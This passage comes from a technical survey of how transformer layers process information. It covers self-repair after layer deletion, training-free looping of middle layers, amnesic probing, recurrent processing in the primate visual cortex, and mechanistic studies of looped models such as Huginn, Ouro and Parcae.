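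The four stages are much coarser than a reading that gives each layer its own step. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may overlap in one layer, and that individual tokens may take different routes. As with Greff's groups of blocks, refinement can happen within each stage. The swaps hardly test the order of the stages, because most exchange two layers from the same stage. Moving a whole group of layers past another would be a better test.

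### How later layers can hide a deletion

Deleting a layer may have little effect because later layers make up for it. Lad and colleagues mention this self-repair as a possible reason for the robustness they found. McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

Suppose layer 10 adds 3 points to the correct token's score, and layer 20 then adds whatever is needed to bring the score to 5.

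| Run | Layer 10 adds | Layer 20 adds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Layer 10 deleted | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Layer 10 deleted, layer 20 held at its ordinary output | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An experimenter who only deleted layer 10 would conclude that it contributes nothing, although it normally supplies most of the score. Deleting layer 10 while holding layer 20 at its ordinary output reveals layer 10's direct contribution, but misses its effects through layer 20. If layer 10 computed "spider" and layer 20 used that to compute "8", freezing layer 20 would make layer 10 look unimportant.

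Self-repair could occur because layers continually correct an estimate and so absorb disturbances, or because a backup mechanism becomes active only when another component fails. In either case, a small effect from deleting a layer shows only that the network can manage without it. The layer may still do important work in an ordinary run.

### Running the middle layers again without retraining

If the middle layers refine an estimate, running them again might refine it further. Lys, Gripon and colleagues tested this in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They made a version of the model for every range of consecutive layers, running that range three times, and tested each version on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Every version scored below the original model's 68.75%, and some scored close to chance.

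They did better when each pass started from the average of the states so far. After choosing the range of layers on WinoGrande, they scored 69.53% there and raised Gemma's score on school maths problems from 25.02% to 26.00%. These gains are smaller than the stated errors of about 1.3 and 1.2 points, as are most of the others. Comparing the two versions question by question would have been a more sensitive test. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed. Random noise of the same size as the loop's effect usually did worse than the loop, which suggests the direction of the change matters.

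Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain the failure of plain repetition with an analogy from numerical analysis. Euler's method approximates a curve by a series of straight steps. They treat a block of layers g as a single such step from x to g(x). Running the block K times takes K full steps and carries the state further than the later layers were trained to expect. They therefore take K smaller steps:

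x_(k+1) = x_k + (1/K) · (g(x_k) − x_k)

Looping the four middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B in this way with K = 2 raised its average score on 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Looping six layers lowered it by 0.82 points, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.73. The best single result was Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rise from 57.1% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Of 45 combinations of model and test, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points and six got worse by more than that.

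Undamped repetition generally did far worse. In one experiment, six full passes cut the 16-task average by 17.71 points, although one of the paper's tables shows a gain of 0.51 for two full passes, almost as much as for the damped version.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Chen and colleagues say they did not tune the method for individual combinations, but their appendix lists the best configuration found for each, and the layers and number of passes differ between them. A cleaner test used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with settings fixed in advance. All eight accuracy scores rose, by 0.19 to 1.14 points. This consistency is encouraging, but some gains are tiny. The 0.22-point gain on GPQA-Main, a science test with 448 questions, amounts to one more correct answer.

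An independent attempt on larger models found no benefit. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, a company blog post about experiments from October 2026, reports results for dozens of settings on Qwen3.8-27B and the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. None improved MMLU-Pro accuracy beyond noise, and looping the first four layers of the 27-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy from 60.85% to 11%. The post has not been peer reviewed, and both models have an unusual kind of layer that complicates looping. The results are still a reason to doubt that the gains Chen and colleagues report carry over to larger models, especially since those gains were already smaller at 30 billion parameters.

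Digisensus also found an apparent improvement that was mostly a change in the format of the reply. Flash-Next often starts its reply with a word instead of an answer letter, and looping raised the probability of the wrong letters as well as the correct one. In one setting, the letters together gained 7.75 percentage points, while the correct letter's share among them rose by only 0.15.

### What the repeated layers suggest about refinement

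A damped loop adds little refinement, even when it helps. With K = 2, the model takes half a step, recomputes the direction, and takes another half step. If the direction hardly changes, the state ends up about where one ordinary pass would have put it. In the toy loop that halves the gap to 8, starting from 0, one ordinary pass reaches 4, two full passes reach 6, and two damped passes reach only 3.5. A network that works like this loop should benefit from full passes and lose a little from damped ones, but the language models mostly did the reverse.

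Poor final accuracy doesn't rule out that the repeated layers refine the estimate. The extra passes may improve it but produce a state that the later layers never received in training and can't process well.

Other results make it unlikely that the middle layers are simply approaching a fixed point. Chen and colleagues tried several methods for reaching a fixed point faster, but none beat the simple damped loop, and one lost 18 points after eight passes. Methods more accurate than Euler's also did worse, although they should have done better if the layers were following a smooth curve. Chen and colleagues concede that the looped block neither follows such a curve nor reliably pulls nearby states together.

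Repetition also works differently in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many alternative MLPs and a router picks a few of them for each token. On a second pass the state is slightly different, so the router may pick other MLPs, and two virtual layers with the same weights can then do different work. Chen and colleagues blame this change in routing for the poor results of looping a whole block in such models. In Moonlight-16B-A3B, looping the block lowered the score on a science test by 1.45 points, while repeating each layer before moving to the next raised it by 0.51.

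Researchers can also rerun layers at a single token position through back-patching, which copies the state from a late layer into an earlier one so that the layers in between process it a second time. This is useful for two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Suppose the layers that can supply leg counts come before the layer where "spider" becomes available. The model would fail in one pass, but could succeed if "spider" were copied back to an earlier layer. If back-patching helped with such questions but not with one-step questions of similar difficulty, that would be evidence for layers having separate functions more than for general refinement.

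### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Deleting a layer removes everything the layer adds. To test whether the model uses one decodable property, researchers have to remove that property and leave the rest of the state alone. Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. In the simplest case, a probe reads the property along one direction w of length 1, and the researcher subtracts the state's component in that direction:

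h → h − (w · h) w

The researcher then lets the model continue and checks whether its behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property does not necessarily show how much the model relies on that property for its task.

The removal has to be complete and selective. If it misses a second copy of the property, the model may behave as before and the property will seem unused. If it also removes something else, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech, the property may seem more important than it is. Later layers can also recompute the property from other information in the state, which is another form of self-repair.

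In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues asked whether a probe's weights identify the features that drive a model's behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to give each one the wrong true-or-false label. Their probe, a single direction at layer 20, separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

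They broke the hidden state into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. If feature i has direction d_i and strength f_i, the probe's reading is roughly

w · h ≈ f_1 (w · d_1) + f_2 (w · d_2) + …

One ranking ordered the 16,384 features by how closely their directions matched the probe, measured by the size of w · d_i. The other ordered them by how strongly a small change in each feature would shift the model's output between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both, though chance would produce fewer than one on average.

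The team then removed sets of 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by match with the probe and by strength | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best match with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Greatest effect from a small change | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features that best matched the probe changed its reading about three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped only half as many answers. One reason is that the match ignores how strongly active a feature is. A feature with a match of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's reading, while one with a match of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. Selecting features by both match and strength gave the set with the largest effect on behaviour.

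Selecting the features shared between the rankings works better than using only the ranking that measured each feature's effect on the answer. The top features from that ranking alone flipped only 5.4% of answers.

In this case, the model does use what the probe finds, since removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. But the flips don't show that the direction is a simple record of truth. In a run of 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way.

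Tiwari and colleagues studied mainly one model and one layer, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The direction predicted almost perfectly whether a statement was true, yet removing it left about 82% of the answers unchanged. The model may have had the same information in other directions, later layers may have compensated for the removal, or those answers may never have depended on the direction.

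## Evidence of recurrent processing in the visual system

Neuroscientists studied the visual system stage by stage before anyone probed a language model. The ventral stream, the brain's main route for recognising objects, runs from the first visual area of the cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) put the delay between neighbouring areas at around 10 ms. Meaningful information about an object reaches IT about 100 ms after the image appears, which seems to leave time for little more than one pass through these areas. Researchers therefore often modelled the areas as successive layers of a feedforward network.

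The anatomy of the visual system has never fitted a purely feedforward model well. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has at least one lateral or feedback counterpart. Lateral connections link neurons within an area, and feedback connections run from higher areas to lower ones. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* notes that responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex also keep changing while the image stays the same.

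GPT-2 has no feedback connections, so feedback in the cortex is not evidence about how GPT-2 works. But neuroscientists record the same brain areas over time, and have had to ask what decoding can show when the information in an area changes.

### Images that take longer to recognise

Kar et al. (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution …*, looked for images that primates recognise easily but a feedforward network doesn't. They showed 1,320 images for 100 ms each to 88 people and two monkeys, who chose after each image which of two objects it had shown. AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, did the same task using linear classifiers on its second-to-last layer. The team measured accuracy with d′, which is zero for guessing. The primates scored at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images, while the difference was at most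 0.4 in either direction on 149 "control" images.

The team recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex, divided the recordings into 10-ms windows, and trained separate linear classifiers for each window, much as a probing study trains a probe for each layer. An image's solution time was when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. The median was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

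IT neurons began responding to both groups of images within 0.2 ms of each other, so the challenge images didn't simply reach IT later. The delay was still about 24 ms after the team equalised low-level properties such as contrast, and about 28 ms when the monkeys looked at the images without doing the task.

A linear classifier measures how easy an object's identity is to extract, so the delay doesn't show that the information was absent at 115 ms. It did become easier to extract over the next 30 ms, which by Kar et al.'s estimate is long enough for at least two more processing stages. They consider recurrence the simplest explanation but can't tell which circuit is responsible. It could be feedback from IT to lower areas, lateral connections within IT, or input from the prefrontal cortex or structures below the cortex. They call for experiments that suppress each of these separately.

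They also used the networks' features to predict the IT responses. AlexNet explained 44% of the explainable variation between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% at later times. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses 5.8 percentage points better than the shallower networks did. CORnet, a recurrent network with only four areas, also predicted them better than the shallower networks did. Its early passes were better at predicting the early IT responses, and its later passes the later ones.

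The late responses are therefore evidence against a shallow feedforward network, but a deep one can match them about as well as a recurrent one. The case for recurrence also depends on anatomy, since the ventral stream has about half a dozen areas rather than twenty or more. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues report more direct support in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, where recurrence was the main predictor of similarity to the brain and of accuracy on photographs among variants of a related network, CORnet-S.

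In another experiment, Kar et al. replaced each image with a scrambled pattern, called a mask. The mask reduced accuracy more for challenge images than for control images when the image had been visible for 34 to 134 ms, but not when it had been visible for 267 ms. In a strict pipeline, the mask would follow the image from area to area without catching up, so it shouldn't disrupt the later stages, whereas in a recurrent system the mask arrives while the lower areas are still contributing to the answer. The argument is weaker if each area needs time to accumulate its input, because a mask would then disrupt a feedforward system too.

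*Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* describes a related effect in people. With shorter viewing times, the first sweep of activity peaked earlier but information about the object's category peaked later, and a single sweep at fixed speed would not produce these opposite shifts.

The control images may still have required feedback. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* notes that feedback can affect the area immediately below within about 10 ms. Feedback could therefore contribute even to the earliest decodable responses in IT.

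### A category that appears in the higher area first

In *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019) followed the content of three regions over time instead of comparing images. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head, to record 15 people looking at 92 pictures. The regions were early visual cortex (V1 to V3), an intermediate region, and a high-level region that includes the human counterpart of IT.

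At each moment, they calculated how differently a region responded to the two pictures in each of the 4,186 possible pairs. For example, if a region's response patterns are similar for all faces but different for everything else, the region distinguishes faces from other things. They then estimated how much simple image features, faces, and animacy (the distinction between living and non-living things) contributed to each region's differences at each moment.

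In the high-level region, simple features peaked at about 100 ms, faces at about 130 ms, and animacy at about 160 ms. Animacy disappeared from that region at around 200 ms. At about 260 ms, it returned there and first became prominent in the intermediate region.

Ordering the regions by when animacy became decodable would therefore put the high-level region before the intermediate one, the reverse of the anatomical order. Some of the signal may have leaked between regions, a known difficulty with MEG. But leakage is instantaneous, so it can't easily explain a 100 ms gap between the two peaks.

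Kietzmann and colleagues also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's recent past helps predict another region's present beyond what the second region's own past predicts. They found that it did in both directions. The forward influence appeared at around 70 ms, while the backward influence grew more gradually, with peaks between about 110 and 260 ms. A third region that drives both could produce such a pattern, though they think this unlikely here.

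For the comparison of models, they trained six-layer networks to reproduce the changing tables of differences, using 141,000 other images. In the recurrent network, the activity of layer n at time t is

h_n(t) = max(0, W_n·h_(n−1)(t−1) + L_n·h_n(t−1) + T_n·h_(n+1)(t−1) + b_n)

where W_n carries input from the layer below, L_n from the layer itself, and T_n from the layer above. The feedforward networks had no T_n, and in place of L_n each unit had only a connection to itself, which let its activity build up over time. The team gave the feedforward networks larger filters so that they had about as many parameters (3.0 and 4.3 million, compared with 4.0 million).

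In the equation, layer n depends on more than the layer below it. The Markov property therefore doesn't hold from layer to layer, so the regions of such a network can't be read as successive steps. The property does hold over time if the state includes all the layers at once.

One test was how well the models' average difference between pictures followed the human data over time, using new pictures and MEG data held out from training:

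| Region | Correlation, feedforward | Correlation, recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High-level | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The recurrent network was also better at matching the detailed patterns and at classifying images (73.9% against about 64%). The comparison is fair because the networks had equal numbers of layers and similar numbers of parameters. It leaves open whether a deeper feedforward network could match the data, since none was trained on the MEG data.

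*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combines electrical recordings from 31 people with brain scans from 27. Its results support the view that recurrence changes what a region encodes. Recurrent activity affected early visual cortex first and then a higher region that responds to objects, where the encoded features shifted from medium complexity to higher complexity.

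### Temporal generalisation

Training a new decoder for every moment shows when a property is decodable, but not whether the brain encodes it in the same way throughout. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) recommends training a decoder at each time point and testing it at all of them. With 100 time points, this gives a 100-by-100 matrix whose rows are training times and whose columns are testing times. The diagonal is the ordinary decoding curve.

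When a state is sustained, a decoder trained at any moment works at every other moment, which produces a square of high accuracy. A chain of distinct, short-lived states produces high accuracy only near the diagonal. The diagonal may look the same in both cases.

In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes*, King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) found both patterns in MEG recordings of people listening to sounds. A sound that differed from the ones just before it led to a series of short-lived states, while an unexpected sequence of five sounds led to a state that lasted several hundred milliseconds. King and Dehaene cite studies in which IT had a square matrix in one task and a diagonal one in another, so the same area can show either pattern. In Kar et al.'s IT recordings, decoders trained on activity from about 100 to 130 ms failed at later times, so the format of object identity changed even within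 a single fixation.

Belrose and colleagues did much the same with network depth when they applied one layer's translator to other layers.

A diagonal matrix shows that the code changes, but it doesn't show that different operations change it. Suppose a decoder learns at 100 ms to tell faces from houses, and its accuracy then depends on what happens to the pattern:

| What happens to the pattern | Tested at 100 ms | Tested at 200 ms | Tested at 300 ms |
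|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three groups of neurons hold it in turn | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| One rule rotates it by 90 degrees every 100 ms | 100% | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, the pattern for a face is at right angles to the original after one rotation. After two rotations it is the exact opposite of the original, so the decoder classifies every face as a house. A new decoder trained at each time would still score 100%. King and Dehaene report such below-chance results from several experiments and leave open why they occur.

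A single rule can reproduce the middle row exactly by moving the pattern to the next group of neurons at every step. An apparent chain of stages may therefore be one operation repeated, as in a looped model.

A square matrix is also ambiguous. The brain may keep a stable representation of "face" while it works out whose face it is, and a decoder trained only on faces and houses would miss that identification. Stability also doesn't show whether the brain is actively maintaining a signal or nothing has overwritten it yet.

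Noise and timing can also change the matrix. If a response starts slightly earlier on some trials than on others, averaging blurs a chain so that it looks more sustained. Decoders often generalise better from strong signals to weak ones than from weak to strong, which makes the matrix asymmetric even if the underlying pattern is constant. In recordings from outside the head, each sensor also measures a mixture of signals from many neurons. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* therefore treats successful generalisation only as suggestive evidence that similar neurons are active at both times. King and Dehaene list it as an open question whether sensory processing consists of discrete stages or a continuous cascade.

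### What remains after unrolling

Any recurrent network that stops after a finite number of steps unrolls into a deeper feedforward network, just as a looped language model does. Liao and Poggio point out that, in the simplest case, the result is a residual network whose blocks all have the same weights. They conjecture that very deep residual networks work well because they efficiently model the recurrent computations that recognition requires.

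In tests on small photographs, residual networks kept most of their accuracy when the steps shared weights. A recurrent network with two areas and shared weights outperformed two residual networks that had separate weights and more parameters. As in the weight-sharing experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues, though, performance generally suffered unless each step had its own normalisation statistics, so the passes were not quite identical.

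van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, accept that the two forms are equivalent but deny that this makes recurrence dispensable to neuroscience. An unrolled network needs a separate physical copy of every area for every time step, and such a network may be too large to fit in an animal's brain. A recurrent one reuses the same neurons and connections. The saving is only available when repeating the same function is useful, so not every deep feedforward network can be compressed in this way.

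A recurrent system can also vary its depth. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a model by Spoerer and colleagues that stops once its confidence reaches a threshold, so it takes more steps on difficult images. Changing the threshold let one recurrent network roughly match the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes, with the same average amount of computation. An unrolled diagram of a single run does not show the rule for when to stop.

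A recurrent network and its unrolled copy go through the same states in the same order, so no decoder can distinguish them, even with a complete recording of a run. Interventions can distinguish them, because cutting a connection in the recurrent network removes it from every later pass, whereas the unrolled copy has a separate connection for each pass. Kietzmann and colleagues progressively disabled the lateral and feedback connections in their recurrent model. Classification performance fell most when they disabled connections in the lower layers, particularly the feedback into the layer that modelled early visual cortex. This shows which connections their model relies on. Testing whether the brain relies on similar feedback would require interrupting that feedback while leaving the first feedforward sweep intact.

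Unrolling also makes the stage-by-stage reading more precise. "IT at 110 ms" and "IT at 150 ms" are the same tissue at different points in the unrolled computation, so a claim about what IT does has to include a time. Such points can still form an ordered series of steps, but only if the processing between them does separable jobs. Neither the delay in IT nor a diagonal generalisation matrix shows that it does.

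## Reading language models that loop their layers

A claim about layer 3 of a looped language model must specify which pass it describes, just as a claim about IT cortex must specify a time. Looped models are far easier to study than brains because researchers can record every hidden state exactly, add passes, and start the loop from any state they choose.

### Four designs

Most of the work on reading looped models concerns four families. Huginn is the 3.5-billion-parameter model of 2025 that lets the user set the number of passes. Its opening layers, the prelude, run once on the prompt. A block of layers then loops, and the closing layers, the coda, run once and produce the output. Parcae has the same three parts, with equal numbers of layers in each. Retrofitted Llama has them too, but it began as an ordinary pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B, which its developers then trained to loop its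 middle layers. Ouro has no prelude or coda, so its whole stack loops. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, list the designs:

| Model | Prelude | Looped block | Coda | Input injection | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2 layers | 4 layers | 2 layers | Yes | 32 on average |
| Ouro 1.4B | None | 24 layers | None | No | 4 |
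| Parcae (three sizes) | 2, 4 or 6 layers | 2, 4 or 6 layers | 2, 4 or 6 layers | Yes | 8 on average |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4 layers | 6 layers | 4 layers | Yes | 32 |

At these numbers of passes, Ouro 1.4B has 96 virtual layers, Huginn has 132 and retrofitted Llama has 200.

In the three designs with a prelude, the loop starts from random numbers, and the injected input is the prelude's output, e. Huginn places e next to the current state s_r and multiplies the two by a learned matrix W:

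s_(r+1) = B(W · [s_r, e])

where B is the looped block. Ouro's loop starts from the prompt's word vectors and receives nothing further, so s_(r+1) = B(s_r). After the first pass, the looped state is the only place where Ouro can keep the prompt.

### Huginn through two lenses

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether Huginn reasons in steps without writing them down. Given "(9 + 8) * 2", for example, it might compute 17 on an early pass and 34 on a later one. They told the model to reply with only the answer, showed it four examples answered that way, and ran 16 passes. Huginn unrolls into 2 + 4r + 2 virtual layers for r passes, so 16 passes give 68 layers.

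They decoded the state s after each virtual layer in two ways. One was the logit lens. The other, which they call the coda lens, first runs the state through the model's two closing layers, C:

logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(s))

coda lens = softmax(W_U · norm(C(norm(s))))

Over the first 100 questions, they tracked the average rank of the token that Huginn finally chose. The curve swung up and down with a period of four layers. Under the logit lens, the token ranked fairly high after the first three layers of the block and dropped sharply after the fourth. Under the coda lens, it ranked high only after the fourth. The decoded words show the same reversal:

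| Layer of the looped block | Typical logit-lens tokens | Typical coda-lens tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | Digits | "answer", "clarification" |
| Second | Digits | "answer", "answering" |
| Third | Digits | A mixture of digits and "answer" |
| Fourth | "friendships", "impulse" | Digits |

The swings in the logit-lens curve come from a change of coordinates at the fourth layer. They don't show Huginn losing a number and finding it again sixteen times, because the coda lens reads digits from the same fourth-layer states in which the logit lens finds "friendships". Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer's output looks different because it feeds both the next pass and the coda. The coda lens is less reliable at the first three layers. In training, the coda only receives states from the fourth layer, so its readings after the earlier layers show how it responds to unfamiliar input.

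A network that narrows down a capital city in three distinct steps can produce a perfectly smooth curve. A smooth curve is therefore not strong evidence against hidden reasoning steps, although Lu and colleagues had planned to treat it that way. A jagged curve isn't evidence for steps either if the lens causes the jaggedness.

### The 67 questions

For a more direct test, Lu and colleagues tracked the intermediate result and the final answer separately (6 and 7 in 2 * 3 + 1). They started with about 2,000 arithmetic questions and kept the 67 that Huginn answered correctly and in which the two numbers were different single digits. To avoid the swings, they used only third-layer states for the logit lens and only fourth-layer states for the coda lens. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should rise in the ranking some passes before the answer does.

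Instead, both climbed quickly in the first few passes, and the answer generally ranked ahead of the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought. They also noted that the two numbers swapped places around the sixth pass in most examples. This could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer using the intermediate result, but they left the question to later work.

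The shared early climb is weaker evidence than it looks. Every number in this test was a single digit, and so were the answers in the worked examples. As soon as a state encodes that a digit comes next, all ten digits move to the top of the vocabulary ranking, including the 6 and the 7. Lu and colleagues compared the curves with the word "the", which doesn't rise for this reason. A digit unrelated to the question would have been a better baseline.

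Huginn is also a poor subject for this question because it answers only 19% of the full set correctly, so it may never have learned to compute the intermediate results. In Claude, a much stronger model, the J-lens and activation patching did reveal intermediate results in order.

The last experiment looked for hidden reasoning in the model's test scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.11% with four passes to 4.93% with 32, and stayed near that level up to 256. With written reasoning and 64 passes, accuracy was 24.87%, or 38.13% under more lenient marking. So extra passes are a poor substitute for written steps in this model. Lu and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out hidden reasoning, which may be too subtle or too spread out for their lenses to detect. They recommend activation patching as the next test.

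### One curve or several

A very small loop shows what went wrong with the single curve. The toy loop that halves the gap to 8 can be split into two layers, one that halves the number and one that adds 4. Starting from 0, it gives these states:

| Pass | After the halving layer | After the adding layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| After many passes | 4 | 8 |

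The readings in each column rise smoothly towards a limit, and each row shows the two operations, halving and adding. Plotted in order of virtual layer, the same readings run 0, 4, 2, 6, 3, 7, 3.5, 7.5, which looks like a process that keeps undoing its own progress.

Blayney and colleagues recommend these two ways of grouping the readings from a looped model. Grouping by layer follows one layer through all the passes, like a column of the table, and shows whether its state is still changing. Grouping by pass plots each pass through the block as a separate line, like a row, and shows how the work is divided among the layers. The single curve mixes the two, so a reader may mistake a difference between layers for a change over time. Lu and colleagues in effect grouped by layer when they restricted the 67-question curves to the third or the fourth layer.

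The end of a pass is an especially good place to read the model's state. Huginn's developers trained it with a random number of passes, so its coda has learned to decode the state at the end of any of them. Decoding there shows exactly what the model would output if it stopped at that point, and doesn't require assuming that the output matrix suits a state it never normally receives.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this for 30 passes on 260 four-choice questions. When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, one answer led for at least three passes before a different one won. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, against 25% by chance. The probabilities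 took 54% more passes to stop changing when all the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question. Cui and Ye describe this as a search in which the model commits to an answer, notices a mistake and recovers.

The switches seem real, but refinement at two different speeds could produce them. Suppose the score for "fish" closes half of its distance to 3 on every pass, while the score for "echinoderm" closes a fifth of its distance to 5:

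| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fish" | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| "echinoderm" | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.44 | 2.95 |

"Fish" leads for three passes and then loses, even though the loop only applies one rule to each score and never checks anything. The switches in Huginn led to the correct answer only 52% of the time. Cui and Ye report that cases with a switch were 34% more accurate than those without, but the two groups may contain different questions. To show that the model rejects an answer because it detects an error, researchers would need to intervene on whatever detects the error.

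### Fixed points

After many passes, the toy loop's state is always 4 after the first layer and 8 after the second. Each layer still changes the state, but it receives the same input on every pass and so produces the same output. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point and prove that it always happens when a loop settles. If running layers 1 to k from a state X leads back to X, then running layers 2 to k and then layer 1 from B_1(X) leads back to B_1(X). The same argument covers every layer in the block.

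They tested for this in Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, the 770-million-parameter Parcae and a retrofitted Llama, using 256 school maths problems. For every layer, they measured the distance between its state on each pass and its state on the 128th pass. This distance shrank rapidly in Huginn, Parcae and Llama, but Ouro's states kept drifting and never reached a fixed point.

Earlier work had found that the states for some tokens in Huginn instead circle through a repeating orbit or move steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues counted this behavior in about 0.02% of tokens, and in 0.14% when a long description of the model's persona precedes the question. They chose the thresholds for this count by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them.

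A fixed point makes every kind of reading repeat. A probe or a lens always gives the same output for the same vector, so once layer 3's state stops changing, so do all readings of it. Attention settles as well, since a layer computes its attention pattern from its input with the same weights on every pass. Blayney and colleagues prove a bound of the form

change in attention pattern ≤ c · change in state

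where the constant c depends on the layer's weights and on the size of its input. This matters when counting evidence. A researcher who probes retrofitted Llama's six looped layers over 128 passes gets 768 accuracy scores, but most of them are repeats of the same six.

Input injection seems to be what allows loops to settle. In 12-layer models with random weights, Blayney and colleagues found that it produced stable fixed points with most arrangements of normalisation, while no arrangement was stable without it. Ouro's arrangement stayed unstable even with injection. They explain part of this by writing one pass as

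s_(r+1) = A·s_r + D·e + R

where A is the matrix that carries the old state forward, D is the matrix applied to the injected input, and R is everything nonlinear. The spectral radius of A, written ρ, is the largest factor by which A stretches any of its own characteristic directions. Without R, the loop settles only if ρ is below 1. The toy loop has ρ = 1/2 and an injected 4, so it approaches 8. With ρ = 1 it would give 4, 8, 12, 16 and never settle.

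After training, ρ was 0.48 in retrofitted Llama. The explanation is incomplete because R contains all the attention and MLP computation. It also doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the running state.

### Stages inside each pass

Huginn reuses weights across its 132 virtual layers, so it is implausible that each one does its own job. But the layers inside the looped block have different weights from one another, so they can still divide the work. Blayney and colleagues used three measurements to look for such a division.

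The first, the mixing score, measures how widely a layer spreads its attention, from 0 if each position attends to a single token to 1 if it attends equally to all available tokens. The second is how accurately linear probes, trained separately at every virtual layer, pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions. The third is how often the logit lens favours the right answer. In feedforward models, mixing varies sharply with depth, probe accuracy tends to peak in the middle, and logit-lens accuracy rises towards the end, much as in the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed.

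In most of the looped models, this profile appeared within a single pass and repeated on the next. Ouro's mixing resembled that of the Llama models, although its developers had trained it as a loop from the start. Parcae's resembled that of a control model with the same design but trained with only one pass. Retrofitted Llama kept the profile of the ordinary Llama, which is the least surprising result because it inherited that model's layers. Its prelude and coda handled the first and last parts of the profile, and its loop repeated the middle.

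Ouro has no coda to turn a finished state into a token, so its looped layers must do this. Within each later pass, its logit-lens accuracy falls and then rises, because the early layers take the state out of the format for the next token and the late layers put it back. If accuracy were plotted as a single curve across all passes, the model would appear to lose its answer at the start of each later pass.

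These results make stage language more defensible in looped models, but the claims must describe what a layer does across passes. "The third layer of the block does X on each pass" may well be true, while "virtual layer 35 of Huginn does X" singles out one run of a layer that does much the same thing on every pass. The evidence still comes from averages and decoders, which don't show that the layers' jobs are separable. Huginn's mixing profile also matched no known feedforward model, perhaps because its repeated normalisation suppresses the very large activations that drive the usual pattern.

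Stages within a pass are also compatible with refinement across passes. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose markedly over about the first ten passes and then levelled off. Once the loop has settled, each layer still performs its operation, but the full pass leaves the state unchanged, just as halving 8 and adding 4 gives 8 again in the toy loop. A late pass can therefore show clear stages even if removing it would change nothing.

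Only the models that settle kept their stages when run for more passes than were used in training. Retrofitted Llama's mixing profile stayed constant, while Ouro's drifted away from the one it had learned. To isolate the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a single number ρ replaced the matrix A. They trained every version with eight passes on average and at most 16.

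| | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the state after many passes | Stable | Keeps growing |
| Prediction error beyond 16 passes | Stays level | Rises |
| Mixing profile beyond 16 passes | Stays close to the profile at pass 16 | Drifts |

This is better evidence than the comparison between Llama and Ouro, because those two models differ in many other ways. But it comes from one very small design, and Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or hinders reasoning.

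### Repetition without shared weights
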